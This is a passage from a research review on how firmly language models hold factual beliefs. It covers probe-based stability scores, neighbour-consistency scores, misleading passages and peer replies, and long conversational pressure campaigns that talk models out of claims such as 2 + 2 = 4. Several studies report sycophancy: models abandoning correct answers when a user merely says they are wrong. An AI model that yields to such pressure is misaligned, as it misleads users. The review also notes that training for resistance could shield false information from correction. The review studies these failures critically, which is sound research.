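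The pretrained versions of the same 12 models, before the later training that turns a model into an assistant, also agreed with each other, with medians of 0.26 to 0.38, so that later training did not produce the agreement. The agreement was weaker with the second estimator, and for cities it was close to zero, with a median of 0.05.

### Cities, medicines and words

Beliefs about cities were the most stable overall. Dies and colleagues averaged the scores of each model's beliefs, and the median of these averages was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for words. Cities had the highest typical score in 11 of the 12 models. In the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, beliefs about words were the most stable.

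The varying thresholds can't explain this. In 11 of the 12 models the threshold was highest for cities, so beliefs about cities had to pass a stricter test and still passed it more often.

A more serious complication is that each belief is tested only against claims about its own subject. With Llama 3.1 8B, undecided statements made up 48% of the claims used to test beliefs about cities, compared with 33% for medicines and 60% for words. Most of the undecided statements presumably contain invented names. A model's beliefs about words might look less stable partly because they are tested against more of these statements, although that can't explain the low scores on medicines. Dies and colleagues say that the differences reflect the make-up of the sets of claims as well as the beliefs. Testing all the beliefs against the same claims would remove the problem.

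They suggest that cities score highest because a city's location is a clear-cut fact, whereas knowing medical uses takes specialised knowledge and word meanings are often vague. That is plausible, but familiarity could also explain the difference, as with P-StaT. The experiment doesn't compare well-known cities with obscure ones.

Larger models did not have consistently more stable beliefs. Within some families the smallest model had the lowest scores for cities and medicines, but scores showed no regular trend with the number of parameters or layers. Further training was more clearly associated with stability. When Dies and colleagues compared each assistant model with its pretrained version on the beliefs the two shared, the assistant's beliefs were more stable on average in 28 of 36 comparisons.

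### A test in conversation

A model may still abandon a belief with a high stability score during a conversation. *Belief Revision from Probability* (2023) points out that Leitgeb's stability theory, despite its name, relates an agent's probabilities to one another at a single time. A separate experiment is needed to measure how a model's beliefs change when it learns something new.

Dies and colleagues paired beliefs that had almost the same probability but different stability. Within pairs, probability differed by an average of at most 0.006, and stability by an average of 0.07 to 0.30. The model first judged each statement true or false. The researchers then expressed doubt three times, with messages such as "I'm not convinced. Can you think it over one more time?" They used the same messages in the same order for both statements in a pair. They kept only pairs in which both first answers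 agreed with the probe, which left about 280 to 360 pairs for each model and subject.

After every message, the researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to its first answer. "Movement" is the average size of the change in this probability from one round to the next. If the probability goes from 0.95 to 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, the movement is 0.05.

The less stable beliefs moved more, on average, in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject (10 of 12 in each subject). The median difference was 0.011 for cities, 0.026 for medicines and 0.022 for words. Many individual estimates were imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval included zero in 24 cases. It was wholly positive in 11 and wholly negative in one, Llama 3.2 3B on cities. If stability made no difference, about one of the 36 intervals would be wholly positive on average, so 11 is good evidence of an association in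 at least some models. The association is small, typically one to three percentage points per round.

All 11 clear results came from models with 27 billion parameters or fewer, and ten of them came from the Gemma and Mistral families. For the two largest models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, all six intervals included zero, and Qwen's estimate was slightly negative for two subjects. These results are little evidence that the score would predict the behaviour of the newest systems, which are far more capable than any of the 12 models tested.

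Movement also counts rises in confidence as well as falls, which makes it an odd measure of whether a belief gives way. A model that became surer of its answer under questioning, going from 0.70 to 0.80 to 0.90 to 0.95, would have a movement of 0.083, more than the model in the earlier example that was losing confidence. Dies and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that less stable beliefs fluctuate more. A version that counted only falls, or only changes of answer, would need no new data and would be closer to what most people mean by a firm belief.

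Another problem is that the model may have been surer of its first answer for one belief in a pair than for the other, even though the probe gave both beliefs the same probability. An answer that starts at 0.75 might well move more than one that starts at 0.99, even if the two beliefs are equally stable. Matching pairs on the model's initial support for its answer, as well as on the probe's probability, would rule this out.

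The association weakened when Dies and colleagues changed the method. With the second estimator, the less stable beliefs moved more in 26 of 36 combinations, and with the mean-difference probe, the direction of the difference was inconsistent. In the pretrained models, the differences were mostly close to zero. Dies and colleagues suggest that these models are bad at the task because they weren't trained to follow instructions over several turns. That may be right, but it would mean that their stability scores have not been tested against their behavior.

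## Consistency across related questions

Xu and colleagues, in *Illusions of Confidence?*, asked a language model thirty times which queen had founded the Queen's Medical Center with King Kamehameha IV of Hawaii, and it correctly named Queen Emma every time. But it answered no when they asked whether people remember Emma as the founder of a hospital in Hawaii. It also changed its original answer to Queen Victoria when the prompt first mentioned that Victoria had reigned over the United Kingdom.

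The case illustrates the idea that a model should hold a fact more firmly when its answers to related questions support it. A model that also identified Emma as the founder of a hospital could not switch to Victoria without contradicting that answer. Graded belief stability checks each belief against more than a thousand mostly unrelated claims, whereas this approach uses only related ones.

### Paraphrases, stored beliefs and logical consistency

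Early work studied consistency for its own sake, not as a sign of firmness. The simplest check is paraphrase consistency, or whether a model gives the same answer when the question is reworded. Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, cite 2021 work by Elazar and colleagues as part of the evidence that models' answers tend to be inconsistent. Also in 2021, Kassner and colleagues proposed adding components around a model to make its answers consistent. Their system, BeliefBank, stores the answers outside the network and changes some of those that clash. The resulting consistency belongs to the whole system, so it is weak evidence of how firmly the model's weights support a fact. Paraphrase consistency is also weak evidence of firmness, because Dutta and colleagues got models to abandon many answers that had stayed the same when the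 question was reworded.

Betz and Richardson suggest a reason why a model's answers to related questions conflict. They found that XLM-RoBERTa, a model from 2019, placed Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris and Paris north of Warsaw. Each training text may be consistent, but a model learns from many authors at once. Suppose three authors rank three tennis players from tallest to shortest:

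- The first ranks them Ana, Bea, Cleo.
- The second ranks them Bea, Cleo, Ana.
- The third ranks them Cleo, Ana, Bea.

Two of the three authors think Ana is taller than Bea, two think Bea is taller than Cleo, and two think Cleo is taller than Ana. A model that followed the majority on each question would give three answers that cannot all be true, even though no author contradicts herself.

To test this explanation, the researchers trained 120 small models from scratch on an artificial language that can express only which of two items ranks higher. Each model learned from texts by 5, 15 or 25 simulated authors, each of whom ranked the items consistently. The researchers then hid the symbol for "higher" or "lower" in a sentence and treated the probability the model gave to each symbol as its degree of belief. When most authors had expressed a view on a claim, the model's degree of belief was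 close to the share who accepted it.

If three claims can't all be true, the two lowest degrees of belief should add up to no more than 1. In the tennis example, each degree of belief is 2/3, so the two lowest add up to 1.33 and break the rule. Some models broke it in up to one in five cases. Violations were more common where the authors' combined views were more often circular (r = 0.54).

The models became more consistent after training on texts they had generated from their own strongest beliefs. In one group, the rate of violations fell from about 15% to less than 4%. More training on the original texts brought no comparable improvement. So a model can give inconsistent answers because its sources disagree, even if it has learned from plenty of text on the subject. When the answers concern an obscure fact that nobody disputes, the more likely cause seems to be that the model doesn't know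 the surrounding facts.

In a second study, *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), Betz and Richardson tested how similar models respond to evidence against a belief. They measured how deeply a claim is embedded, which is close to its centrality, by the distance between its two items in the shared ranking. If the ranking is a, b, c, d, e, f, swapping the neighbours c and d contradicts no other claim, but putting f before c contradicts several, because c comes before d and d comes before f.

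The models responded faster to evidence against weakly embedded beliefs, as expected if centrality makes a belief firm. However, they had also assigned those beliefs lower probabilities from the start. Betz and Richardson attribute this to how the cases were selected, since deeply embedded claims occur only where the authors share a lot of background knowledge, which also strengthens a model's beliefs. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of centrality from that of initial belief probability.

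New evidence also spread through a model's other beliefs only if the model kept generating texts and training on them. When the researchers trained a model on the new claim alone, it accepted the claim but its beliefs became badly inconsistent. Real models learn far richer languages from far more text, so these effects may differ in size for them.

### A score for the facts around an answer

Xu and colleagues turned the idea of supporting answers into a score for individual facts, which they call Neighbor-Consistency Belief (NCB). The formula is

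NCB = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m).

Here p is the share of attempts in which the model answers the target question correctly, p₁ to pₘ are the shares for the neighbouring questions, and m is the number of neighbours. Suppose the model always answers the target correctly and answers four neighbours correctly in 1.0, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 of attempts. The product of these four shares is 0.36, and the score is its fourth root, about 0.77. If all four shares were 0.9, the score would be 0.9. Low shares reduce this score more than they would reduce an ordinary average, which is 0.80 for the first set. A single neighbour that the model always got wrong would reduce the score to 0.

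The justification comes from Bayes' theorem. Xu and colleagues distinguish a model that has connected knowledge of a fact from one that has memorised it in isolation. Suppose the first answers a question about each neighbouring fact correctly with a probability of 0.95, and the second guesses, with a probability of 0.5. If the answers are otherwise independent, two correct answers favour connected knowledge by (0.95/0.5)², or about 4 to 1, and eight favour it by about 170 to 1. Taking the root makes facts with different numbers of neighbours comparable, but it removes this difference by giving two perfect answers the same score as eight. It's therefore better to read the score as an average of how well the model knows the surrounding facts than as the probability that its knowledge is connected.

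Despite its name, the score measures correctness. A model with a coherent but false picture of a subject would score close to 0, because it would get the main question and many of the related ones wrong. Researchers therefore can't use the score to test whether related false beliefs make a model hold an error firmly. To test that, they would have to count the answers that fit the model's own belief, true or not.

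Xu and colleagues collected 2,000 questions from three existing sets, with 500 each on science and technology, arts and culture, social sciences, and sports. They rewrote the questions so that the answers would not change over time. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, generated the neighbours, of three kinds:

- yes-or-no questions about an attribute of the correct answer, such as a person's profession;
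- yes-or-no questions about something that must be true if the answer is correct;
- multiple-choice questions that require the model to tell the answer apart from similar ones.

A second run of the model had to answer each neighbouring question correctly without seeing the original question. The researchers then checked the remaining neighbouring questions with a web search and kept those that at least two of three human experts approved. On average, each fact had 7.84 neighbouring questions.

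### Pressure from peers and sources

The stress tests use a plausible wrong answer, such as Leibniz where the correct answer is Newton. In the peer tests, the prompt contains replies from simulated AI systems, which either give the wrong answer or make true statements about it. The source tests attribute the interfering text to an anonymous forum post, a technology blog or a respected journal. This text either makes true statements about the wrong answer or attaches the wrong name to neighbouring facts about the correct one.

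Xu and colleagues tested four open models of 30 to 32 billion parameters. For each model, they selected the questions it answered correctly in all 30 attempts and compared the 35% with the highest NCB scores to the 35% with the lowest. Since p was 1 for all these questions, differences in their NCB scores came only from the neighbours. The table shows how far accuracy fell, as a percentage of accuracy without interference, when the prompt contained one interfering item.

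| Model | Questions per group | Peers: low / high NCB | Sources: low / high NCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 233 | 25.7% / 16.0% | 20.5% / 12.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 250 | 28.8% / 17.6% | 24.3% / 14.6% |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 161 | 22.6% / 11.3% | 22.1% / 12.3% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 215 | 28.3% / 18.7% | 19.3% / 11.8% |

The high-scoring groups lost between half and two thirds as much accuracy as the low-scoring ones. When the researchers compared only the top and bottom 20%, the gap under peer pressure widened for three models and narrowed slightly for Qwen3 Thinking. They also tested Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found a gap at every size, with no clear trend. These results are good evidence that answers to neighbouring questions reveal something about resistance that repeating the target question does not.

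The source results need careful interpretation because the false text in one version consists of altered neighbour facts. A model with a high score has already answered questions about those facts correctly, so it is well placed to detect the swapped name. Connected knowledge might well protect a belief in this way, but the test then partly measures the same thing as the score. The gap also appears when peers simply name a wrong answer, which gives the model no such clue.

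Accuracy here covers only attempts that the model answered. Qwen3 Thinking, which is trained to reason before it replies, declined to answer more often on low-scoring questions. Counting those refusals as lost answers would widen its gap.

Asking the models to reconsider in a second turn reduced the losses in nearly every case. For Qwen3's low-scoring group, the loss under peer pressure fell from 28.8% to 16.0%. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering was less reliable, and it increased the loss for Qwen2.5's low-scoring group from 25.7% to 31.6%. With the same instruction, OLMo 2's two groups lost almost the same amount in the source tests, 22.6% and 21.9%. How well the score predicts resistance therefore depends on how the model is asked to answer.

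### Why the pilot study found a larger fall

In the main experiment, even Qwen3 30B's low-scoring group was 70.8% accurate under peer pressure, compared with 33.8% in the pilot study by Xu and colleagues. The gap is partly because the pilot's prompts contained several peers who all confidently gave the same wrong answer, while the main comparison used a single interfering item.

A further test on the same model showed that unanimity matters. Accuracy on low-scoring questions fell from 97% with no wrong peers to 62% when all the peers were wrong, and accuracy on high-scoring questions fell from 98% to 81%. One correct peer among five wrong ones noticeably improved accuracy on both groups, wherever it appeared in the list. Solomon Asch's conformity experiments found something similar in people, who resist a mistaken majority more easily when one other person dissents.

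But 62% and 81% are still far above 33.8%, so unanimous peers can't account for the whole difference. Some of the questions also differed. Each of Qwen3's groups had 250 questions, which were 35% of those it had answered perfectly. It had therefore answered about 700 perfectly, so the pilot's 995 questions must have included some that the main comparison did not. The number or wording of the peers' replies may also have differed. Xu and colleagues don't explain the remaining gap, and the pilot's figure is best read as the result of one severe test rather than a typical loss.

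### Connected facts or popular ones?

Models are usually more accurate on popular subjects, and facts that appear often in training text are harder to remove from their weights. Familiarity might therefore explain both why the high-scoring facts are firmer and why the model answers neighbouring questions correctly. Xu and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 to rate the questions from 1 to 10 for popularity and difficulty. Median popularity was about 7 for the high-scoring questions and about 4 for the low-scoring ones, which were also rated as harder.

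The study did not compare resistance between high- and low-scoring questions of equal popularity and difficulty, so it is unknown whether neighbour consistency predicts resistance independently of these two factors. The two groups differ so much in popularity that this difference could account for a large part of the gap in resistance.

Another result makes familiarity a plausible explanation. When Xu and colleagues calculated the score from a random fifth of the neighbours, or two questions for a typical fact, it still separated the more resistant facts from the less resistant ones. Changing the weights given to the three kinds of neighbour made little difference. If a fact's resistance came from particular connections, one might expect the choice of neighbours to matter, whereas general familiarity with the person or place in the answer would show up in almost any two of them.

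However, the unlearning experiments by Wu and colleagues suggest that a fact's connections to other facts can matter apart from its popularity, at least when removing the fact from a model's weights.

Researchers could test this directly with the existing data by pairing high- and low-scoring questions that have the same popularity and difficulty ratings, then comparing the losses within each pair. For OLMo 2, whose training text is public, they could match questions on how often the subject and answer occur together in that text, which would be more reliable than using another model's ratings.

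### Training a model to keep its answer

Xu and colleagues also tried to make newly learned facts more resistant. They chose 100 facts that Qwen2.5 32B had got wrong and taught them to the model in three ways. The first used 10,000 paraphrased questions and answers, and the second used 10,000 questions and answers based on supporting evidence. The third, Structure-Aware Training, began with the model that had learned from paraphrases and added another stage:

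1. The researchers made two copies of this model, a "teacher" that stayed fixed and a "student" that they went on training.
2. The teacher received a question on its own. The student received the same question after a passage about neighbouring facts or an unrelated passage from the web.
3. Training adjusted the student's weights to bring its probabilities for the answer closer to the teacher's.

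The student thus learned to give the same answer whatever text came first.

| Training | Accuracy without pressure | Under peer pressure | Under source pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 92.4% | 20.1% | 41.6% |
| Supporting evidence | 85.4% | 31.0% | 35.7% |
| Structure-Aware Training | 93.0% | 58.1% | 63.0% |

Xu and colleagues describe the improvement as a reduction in brittleness of about 30%, which corresponds to a gain of 27 to 30 percentage points in average accuracy under pressure. As a share of the accuracy lost to pressure, the reduction is larger, at 38% compared with training on evidence and 47% compared with paraphrases.

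The method clearly works against these tests, but it's doubtful that connections between facts are the reason. The researchers mixed the two kinds of passage, so the student may simply have learned to ignore whatever precedes a question. They didn't train one student on neighbour passages and another on unrelated ones, which would have separated the explanations. The student had also received more training, because it started from a model that had already completed the paraphrase stage.

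A model that ignores preceding text is harder to correct as well as to mislead. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use the method to protect false information from contrary evidence. A fuller evaluation would test whether the trained model still changes its answer when a prompt corrects a real mistake.

### Do models protect general facts?

The NCB score treats all neighbours alike. In Quine's web of belief, however, people protect general claims by giving up more particular ones. Kim and Thorne tested whether language models do the same. They took general scientific facts from an existing collection, used GPT-3.5 to generate observations that contradict them, and selected or edited the results by hand. They used the resulting 1,709 items in three tasks. One item begins with a young amphibian observed living on land, which contradicts the general fact that young amphibians live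 in water.

- In the explanation task, the model chooses between "young amphibians do not live in water" and a special circumstance, such as a lack of food or shelter.
- In the revision task, it chooses which of two statements to revise: the general fact, or a statement that no special circumstance was present.
- In the argument task, it receives the general fact and the observation and writes its own conclusion.

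The table gives the percentage of responses, rounded to whole numbers, that kept the general fact or at least mentioned a special circumstance or a possible error in the observation. In the first two tasks, choosing at random would give 50%.

| Model | Explanation | Revision | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80 | 16 | 33 |
| GPT-3.5 | 84 | 23 | 15 |
| Phi-2 | 91 | 62 | 17 |
| Llama 2 13B | 64 | 43 | 38 |
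| Llama 2 7B | 62 | 48 | 52 |
| Flan-T5 XXL | 83 | 7 | 10 |
| Flan-T5 XL | 81 | 34 | 11 |
| Flan-T5 Large | 66 | 49 | 13 |
| Flan-T5 Base | 61 | 81 | 6 |

All nine models mostly protected the general fact when choosing an explanation, but seven of them mostly gave it up when choosing what to revise, so they did not have a settled tendency to protect general facts. The two tasks used the same items, so GPT-4 must have protected the fact in one task and given it up in the other on at least 64% of the items.

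Neither task isolates such a tendency. In the explanation task, the first option is a wild generalisation from one animal, so a model could reject it without giving the general fact any weight. In the revision task, the general fact openly contradicts the observation, while the alternative states indirectly that something was absent. A model that simply picked the sentence contradicting the observation would choose the general fact every time.

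The models also seem to have treated the observation as reliable. Given that some cardboard is magnetic and that cardboard is always nonmagnetic, GPT-type models tended to answer that the second claim is false, which is correct if the observation is reliable. In a sample of 250 items, models were less likely to uphold the general fact when doing so required questioning the observation than when it required citing an outside condition. Low scores may therefore reflect reliance on the prompt more than weak support for the fact.

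People did not follow Quine's pattern uniformly either. Kim and Thorne gave 100 items from the explanation task to five people and 100 from the revision task to another five. All five in the first group protected the general fact more than half the time, but only three of the five in the second group did. Even the other two protected it more often than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. With so few participants, the study gives only a rough idea of how people would respond. Developers have also since replaced the models it tested, so the percentages shouldn't be taken to describe current systems.

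Kim and Thorne also used finetuning to test whether general facts are harder to overwrite. They trained GPT-2 on the negations of general facts and, separately, on the negations of ordinary facts from a fact-checking collection. Early in training, the model rejected the general facts more often, but it came to reject both kinds at similar rates. When they trained it only on contrary observations, such as a shark in a freshwater lake, it still accepted the general facts after five passes through the data. But models often fail to infer what follows from a new fact, so GPT-2 may have kept the general facts because it didn't connect them with the observations.

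## Contradiction in the prompt and pressure in conversation

Xu and colleagues used misleading prompts to check a score they had calculated from answers to related questions. Other researchers measure firmness directly by the effect of the prompt. The less a false statement changes a model's answer, the more firmly the model seems to hold the fact. Their prompts range from a single sentence to twenty rounds of argument. Longer conversations are closer to how people use language models, but they make it harder to tell whether a model no longer holds a fact or is just deferring to the user.

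### A single false passage

How often a model accepts a passage that contradicts its own answer depends heavily on how the passage is written. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compares two earlier experiments that seem to disagree. Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced one name in an existing passage, so its other details still fitted the original answer, and models ignored the passage about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent passages that supported the wrong answer throughout, and models shown a single passage followed it about 96% of the time.

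Researchers who want to learn about the fact rather than the passage therefore need to average over many passages. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, proposed a way to do this. They first give each passage a persuasion score:

ψ(c, q) = Σₐ p(a | c, q) × log [p(a | c, q) / p(a | q)].

Here q is a question about a particular subject, c is the passage placed before it, and the sum runs over every possible answer a. p(a | c, q) is the probability of an answer after the passage, and p(a | q) is its average probability over all the passages in the test. The score is 0 if the two probabilities are equal for every answer, and it rises as they diverge.

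The susceptibility score of a question is the average of these persuasion scores, with each passage weighted by its probability p(c):

χ(q) = Σ p(c) × ψ(c, q), summed over all passages c.

An easier way to calculate susceptibility uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Susceptibility is the entropy of the average answer probabilities minus the average entropy after each passage. With two possible answers, entropy is 0 bits when one of them is certain and 1 bit when both are equally likely.

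| | Fact A | Fact B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer after passage 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Probability of the correct answer after passage 2 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Average probability | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Entropy of the average | 0.47 bits | 1.00 bits |
| Average entropy after each passage | 0.45 bits | 0.47 bits |
| Susceptibility | 0.02 bits | 0.53 bits |

The choice of passage hardly affects the answer for fact A but largely determines it for fact B. Du and colleagues use natural logarithms, so their scores are in nats instead of bits (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

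The score measures how much the model's answers differ between passages, which isn't quite the same as how easily a passage can mislead it. If both passages cut the probability of the correct answer from 0.95 to 0.05, susceptibility would be 0, because the model would answer the same way after either one. A passage that makes the model surer of the correct answer can also raise the score. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems with a targeted persuasion score, which measures how far a passage moves the model's original answer probabilities towards a chosen target, such as a particular wrong answer. This is closer to a measure of resistance to contradiction.

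### Familiar and unfamiliar subjects

Du and colleagues expected models to be less susceptible on familiar subjects. They tested six Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and whose training text is public. They took 122 relations, such as a country's capital or official language, from a database of facts. For each relation, they used 50 real subjects, 50 invented ones, and 600 short passages that stated an answer plainly, stated it emphatically or denied it. Some questions were open and others were closed (yes or no).

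In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, real subjects were significantly less susceptible than invented ones for 73 of the 122 relations with open questions and for 61 with closed questions. The difference generally grew with model size and was absent in the smallest. Du and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned too little about the real subjects in the remaining relations.

This supports their hypothesis, but a comparison with invented subjects can't show that a model holds some beliefs more firmly than others, because a model has no belief about the capital of a country that doesn't exist. Comparing real subjects is a better test. Du and colleagues counted how often each subject and its answer appeared within 50 words of each other in about a third of the training text. The rank correlation between this count and susceptibility was −0.23, so frequency accounts for only about 5%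 of the variation in rank. The pattern was clearer among very frequent facts, which rarely had high susceptibility scores, while rare facts could have high or low ones.

The design may have weakened the link. Each subject appears in only 6 of the 600 passages, so 99% of the passages used to score a question are about other subjects. If each passage about the question's subject had a persuasion score of 2 bits and the others had 0.05 bits each, the relevant passages would contribute 0.02 bits to the score and the irrelevant ones about 0.05. Graded belief stability has the same weakness. Du and colleagues found that relevant passages were more persuasive for at least 95% of relations with open questions, in every model, so a score based only on those passages would be easy to calculate and more informative.

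The closed questions are also a problem because the correct answer was always "yes", and a passage might make "yes" more likely for reasons unrelated to the fact. Susceptibility on these questions mostly rose with the share of passages after which the model kept its answer, although one would expect it to fall.

### The same test on newer models

Jeripity Venkata tested whether familiarity also protects facts in five much newer models: the open models DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, and the commercial models GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The experiment used 450 questions, mostly about creative works and people, with monthly visits to the subject's Wikipedia page as an estimate of familiarity. Each question followed a sentence that confidently gave a wrong answer, such as the wrong director for a film.

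When the sentence and the question came in one message, the models nearly always adopted the wrong answer. Claude did so 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 97.6%. Familiarity made little difference in four of the models, which followed the sentence at least 94% of the time even for the most popular subjects. But Llama followed it 95% of the time for the least popular subjects and 72% for the most popular.

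In another version, the prompt contained the model's own earlier answer, followed by a message that a new source disagreed. Claude now adopted the wrong answer 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. In all five models, familiarity became a clear predictor of whether the model would follow the new source. The odds were 58% to 69% lower for subjects with ten times as many page views. Llama followed the new source 85% of the time for the least popular third of subjects and 54% of the time for the most popular third.

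The link between familiarity and resistance therefore isn't confined to small, old models, but it appeared mostly when the prompt made the conflict explicit. It's not clear which part of the second prompt mattered, since it added both the model's own answer and an announcement of disagreement. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found that Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview were biased towards answers they had already given, which made them more confident in those answers and reluctant to change them. Some of the resistance under the second prompt may come from this bias rather than from the strength of the original belief.

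The test also included questions that a model had first answered wrongly. Models probably make more such errors on obscure subjects, and a model that was guessing has good reason to accept a source. To show that a model gives up obscure facts more easily even when it knows them, researchers would have to analyze only questions it had first answered correctly, preferably with similar belief probabilities. Jeripity Venkata also warns that the wrong answers varied in plausibility, which could affect how often models accepted them.

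A last experiment varied the instructions. The models followed the document almost every time when told to answer only from it, but between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model, when told to use their own knowledge. In the single-message version, a model may therefore have treated the question as a reading exercise, where the right answer is whatever the text states. If so, its acceptance of the sentence would be weak evidence of how firmly it held the fact.

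### Five basic claims under sustained pressure

Most of these questions concern facts a model could get wrong with little consequence. Sokol and colleagues instead chose five claims they thought any model should treat as fixed: the Earth is round, the Apollo Moon landings happened, Barcelona is not the capital of Spain, evolution is true, and 2 + 2 = 4. In each conversation they asserted the opposite and pressed the model to accept it.

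The study tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek that were available by October 2025, and eight successors in February 2026. Each model had five separate conversations about each claim, lasting up to 14 turns in the first round and up to 20 in the second. The pressure took four general forms: doubts about whether a model trained on text can know anything, appeals to trust between model and user, use of the model's earlier concessions against it, and criticism of how it argued.

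In the first round, all eight models gave way to appeals to trust. In the second, four of the most capable models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) resisted them. The researchers then used sceptical arguments about knowledge, followed by criticism of how the models argued. They report that every model eventually gave way somewhere, although the newer ones held out for longer. They conclude that current models lack core beliefs and can be talked out of even basic truths.

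Some results in the supplement are hard to reconcile with the main account. Sokol and colleagues report in the supplement that GPT-5.2 and the two Claude models resisted on all five claims, and that GPT-5.2 did so through 65 turns. This is compatible with the main account if the supplement covers only the earlier stages of pressure. The results for Gemini 3 Pro are harder to reconcile, because the main account includes it among the models that entirely resisted appeals to trust, but the supplement describes a conversation in which it declared evolution false after such an appeal. It took this back when the pressure continued, and called its earlier agreement a mistake.

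### What counts as giving way

Sokol and colleagues counted a model as failing on a claim if it gave way in any of five conversations about it, a rule that can make a fairly resistant model look unreliable. If a model gave way in one conversation in ten, and the conversations were independent, it would have a 41% chance of failing on a given claim and a 93% chance of failing on at least one of the five claims. Every model could therefore fail on at least one claim even if they all nearly always held firm. The conversations may not have been fully independent, because the researchers set the models to choose the most probable token each time, and this would make both percentages somewhat lower.

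The rule used by Sokol and colleagues is suited to testing whether a failure is possible at all. They defend it by pointing out that a user has one conversation, not an average of several, but that is a reason to report how often a single conversation fails. They also kept introducing new kinds of pressure when the earlier ones didn't work, so the universal result partly reflects their persistence.

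Sokol and colleagues also chose to count suspended judgment as giving way. In one test, they gave GPT-5.2 a "friendly" personality before challenging it about the Moon landings. After a long argument, it granted that it could not verify the reliability of its own training. It said it had no justified probability for the landings and offered 50% only to represent suspended judgment. This is a retraction if belief means continuing to affirm a claim, but the model did not accept that the landings were fake. A person who lost an argument with a philosophical sceptic might say much the same about the existence of the external world, and Sokol and colleagues call some of their own arguments reasonable. Their summary of the main results mentions only endorsement of the false claim, so it does not show how many failures were suspensions of judgment.

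It is also unclear when each conversation ended. The method allowed the researchers to stop as soon as the model gave way, but they continued at least some conversations past that point, and some models recovered. Gemini returned to accepting evolution, and GPT-5-mini, which gave way on all five claims, recovered on several. Stopping at the first failure would have missed these recoveries and made a brief lapse look the same as a lasting change. A record of every turn would let researchers measure how long a model spent on each side of the question, which is a better measure of stability than when it first gave way.

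### Basic facts and ordinary ones

A study of core beliefs should compare them with peripheral ones. If a model gave up 2 + 2 = 4 after 18 turns and the birthplace of a minor painter after two, it would hold the arithmetic much more firmly, even though it gave up both. Sokol and colleagues tested only claims they considered basic, so their results can't show whether models make this distinction.

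The five claims also differ in how foundational they are. Arithmetic is a good candidate for a hinge in Wittgenstein's sense, but the capital of Spain is not. Someone who thought it was Barcelona would have to correct a few other beliefs, but most of her picture of the world would stay the same. Many people reject evolution, and some doubt the Moon landings, without losing the ability to reason or learn. Sokol and colleagues argue that people can't abandon foundational truths in this way, but they didn't test any people in the same conversations. People might well have defended arithmetic to the end and given more varied answers about the other claims.

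*Certainty robustness* (2026) offers an indirect comparison. It describes an experiment in which researchers told a model that its reply was wrong, without giving a reason.

| Model | Correct before | Correct after | Correct answers given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 166 | 14 (8%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 114 | 30 (23%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 49 | 93 (71%) |

Each model also corrected 11 of its wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned 71% of its correct answers here when it was contradicted without any argument, although Sokol and colleagues found it to be one of the most resistant models. It ended one of their conversations rather than accept that 2 + 2 = 5.

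If both results are reliable, the model gives up some claims far less readily than others, as one would expect if it had something like core beliefs. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different questions and different kinds of pressure. The difference may also have little to do with how central the claims are. A flat Earth and a faked Moon landing are famous falsehoods, and developers may have trained their models specifically to reject them. A fairer experiment would apply the same conversational pressure to basic facts, obscure facts and famous falsehoods, and record how many turns passed before the model changed its answer.

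### Deference learned in post-training

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy, could also explain many of these results. Post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant, can reward such agreement, so a model might give up an answer without holding the belief any less firmly.

The differences between models in *Certainty robustness* fit this explanation. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 began with almost the same number of correct answers, but Claude gave up about three times as many. This seems more likely to come from how the two companies trained their models to respond to criticism than from Claude having learned the same sort of facts so much less thoroughly. *Certainty robustness* also attributes Claude's behaviour to deference.

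A simple formula separates the two influences. It is only an illustration. Let s stand for how strongly a model supports a fact, and d for the combined effect of the pressure and the model's tendency to defer. The probability that the model keeps its answer is then

1 / (1 + e^(−(s − d))).

| | d = 1 | d = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fact with s = 3 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Fact with s = 1 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

The model is equally likely to keep the stronger fact under heavy pressure and the weaker one under light pressure. If post-training reduces d from 3 to 1, the model becomes more resistant on both facts without supporting either more strongly. This could explain the improvement between October 2025 and February 2026. Sokol and colleagues think newer models probably resist because of constraints added by their developers, not because they hold the claims more firmly. They acknowledge that they can't confirm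 this from conversations alone.

The test with the "friendly" personality is also consistent with a change in d, since the instructions changed only how the model was supposed to treat the user, not its weights. Sokol and colleagues take the model's eventual retreat as a sign that its earlier resistance was superficial. But the retreat could equally be called superficial, because it depended on an instruction to be friendly. The test covered one model and one claim, so it gives little reason to prefer either reading.

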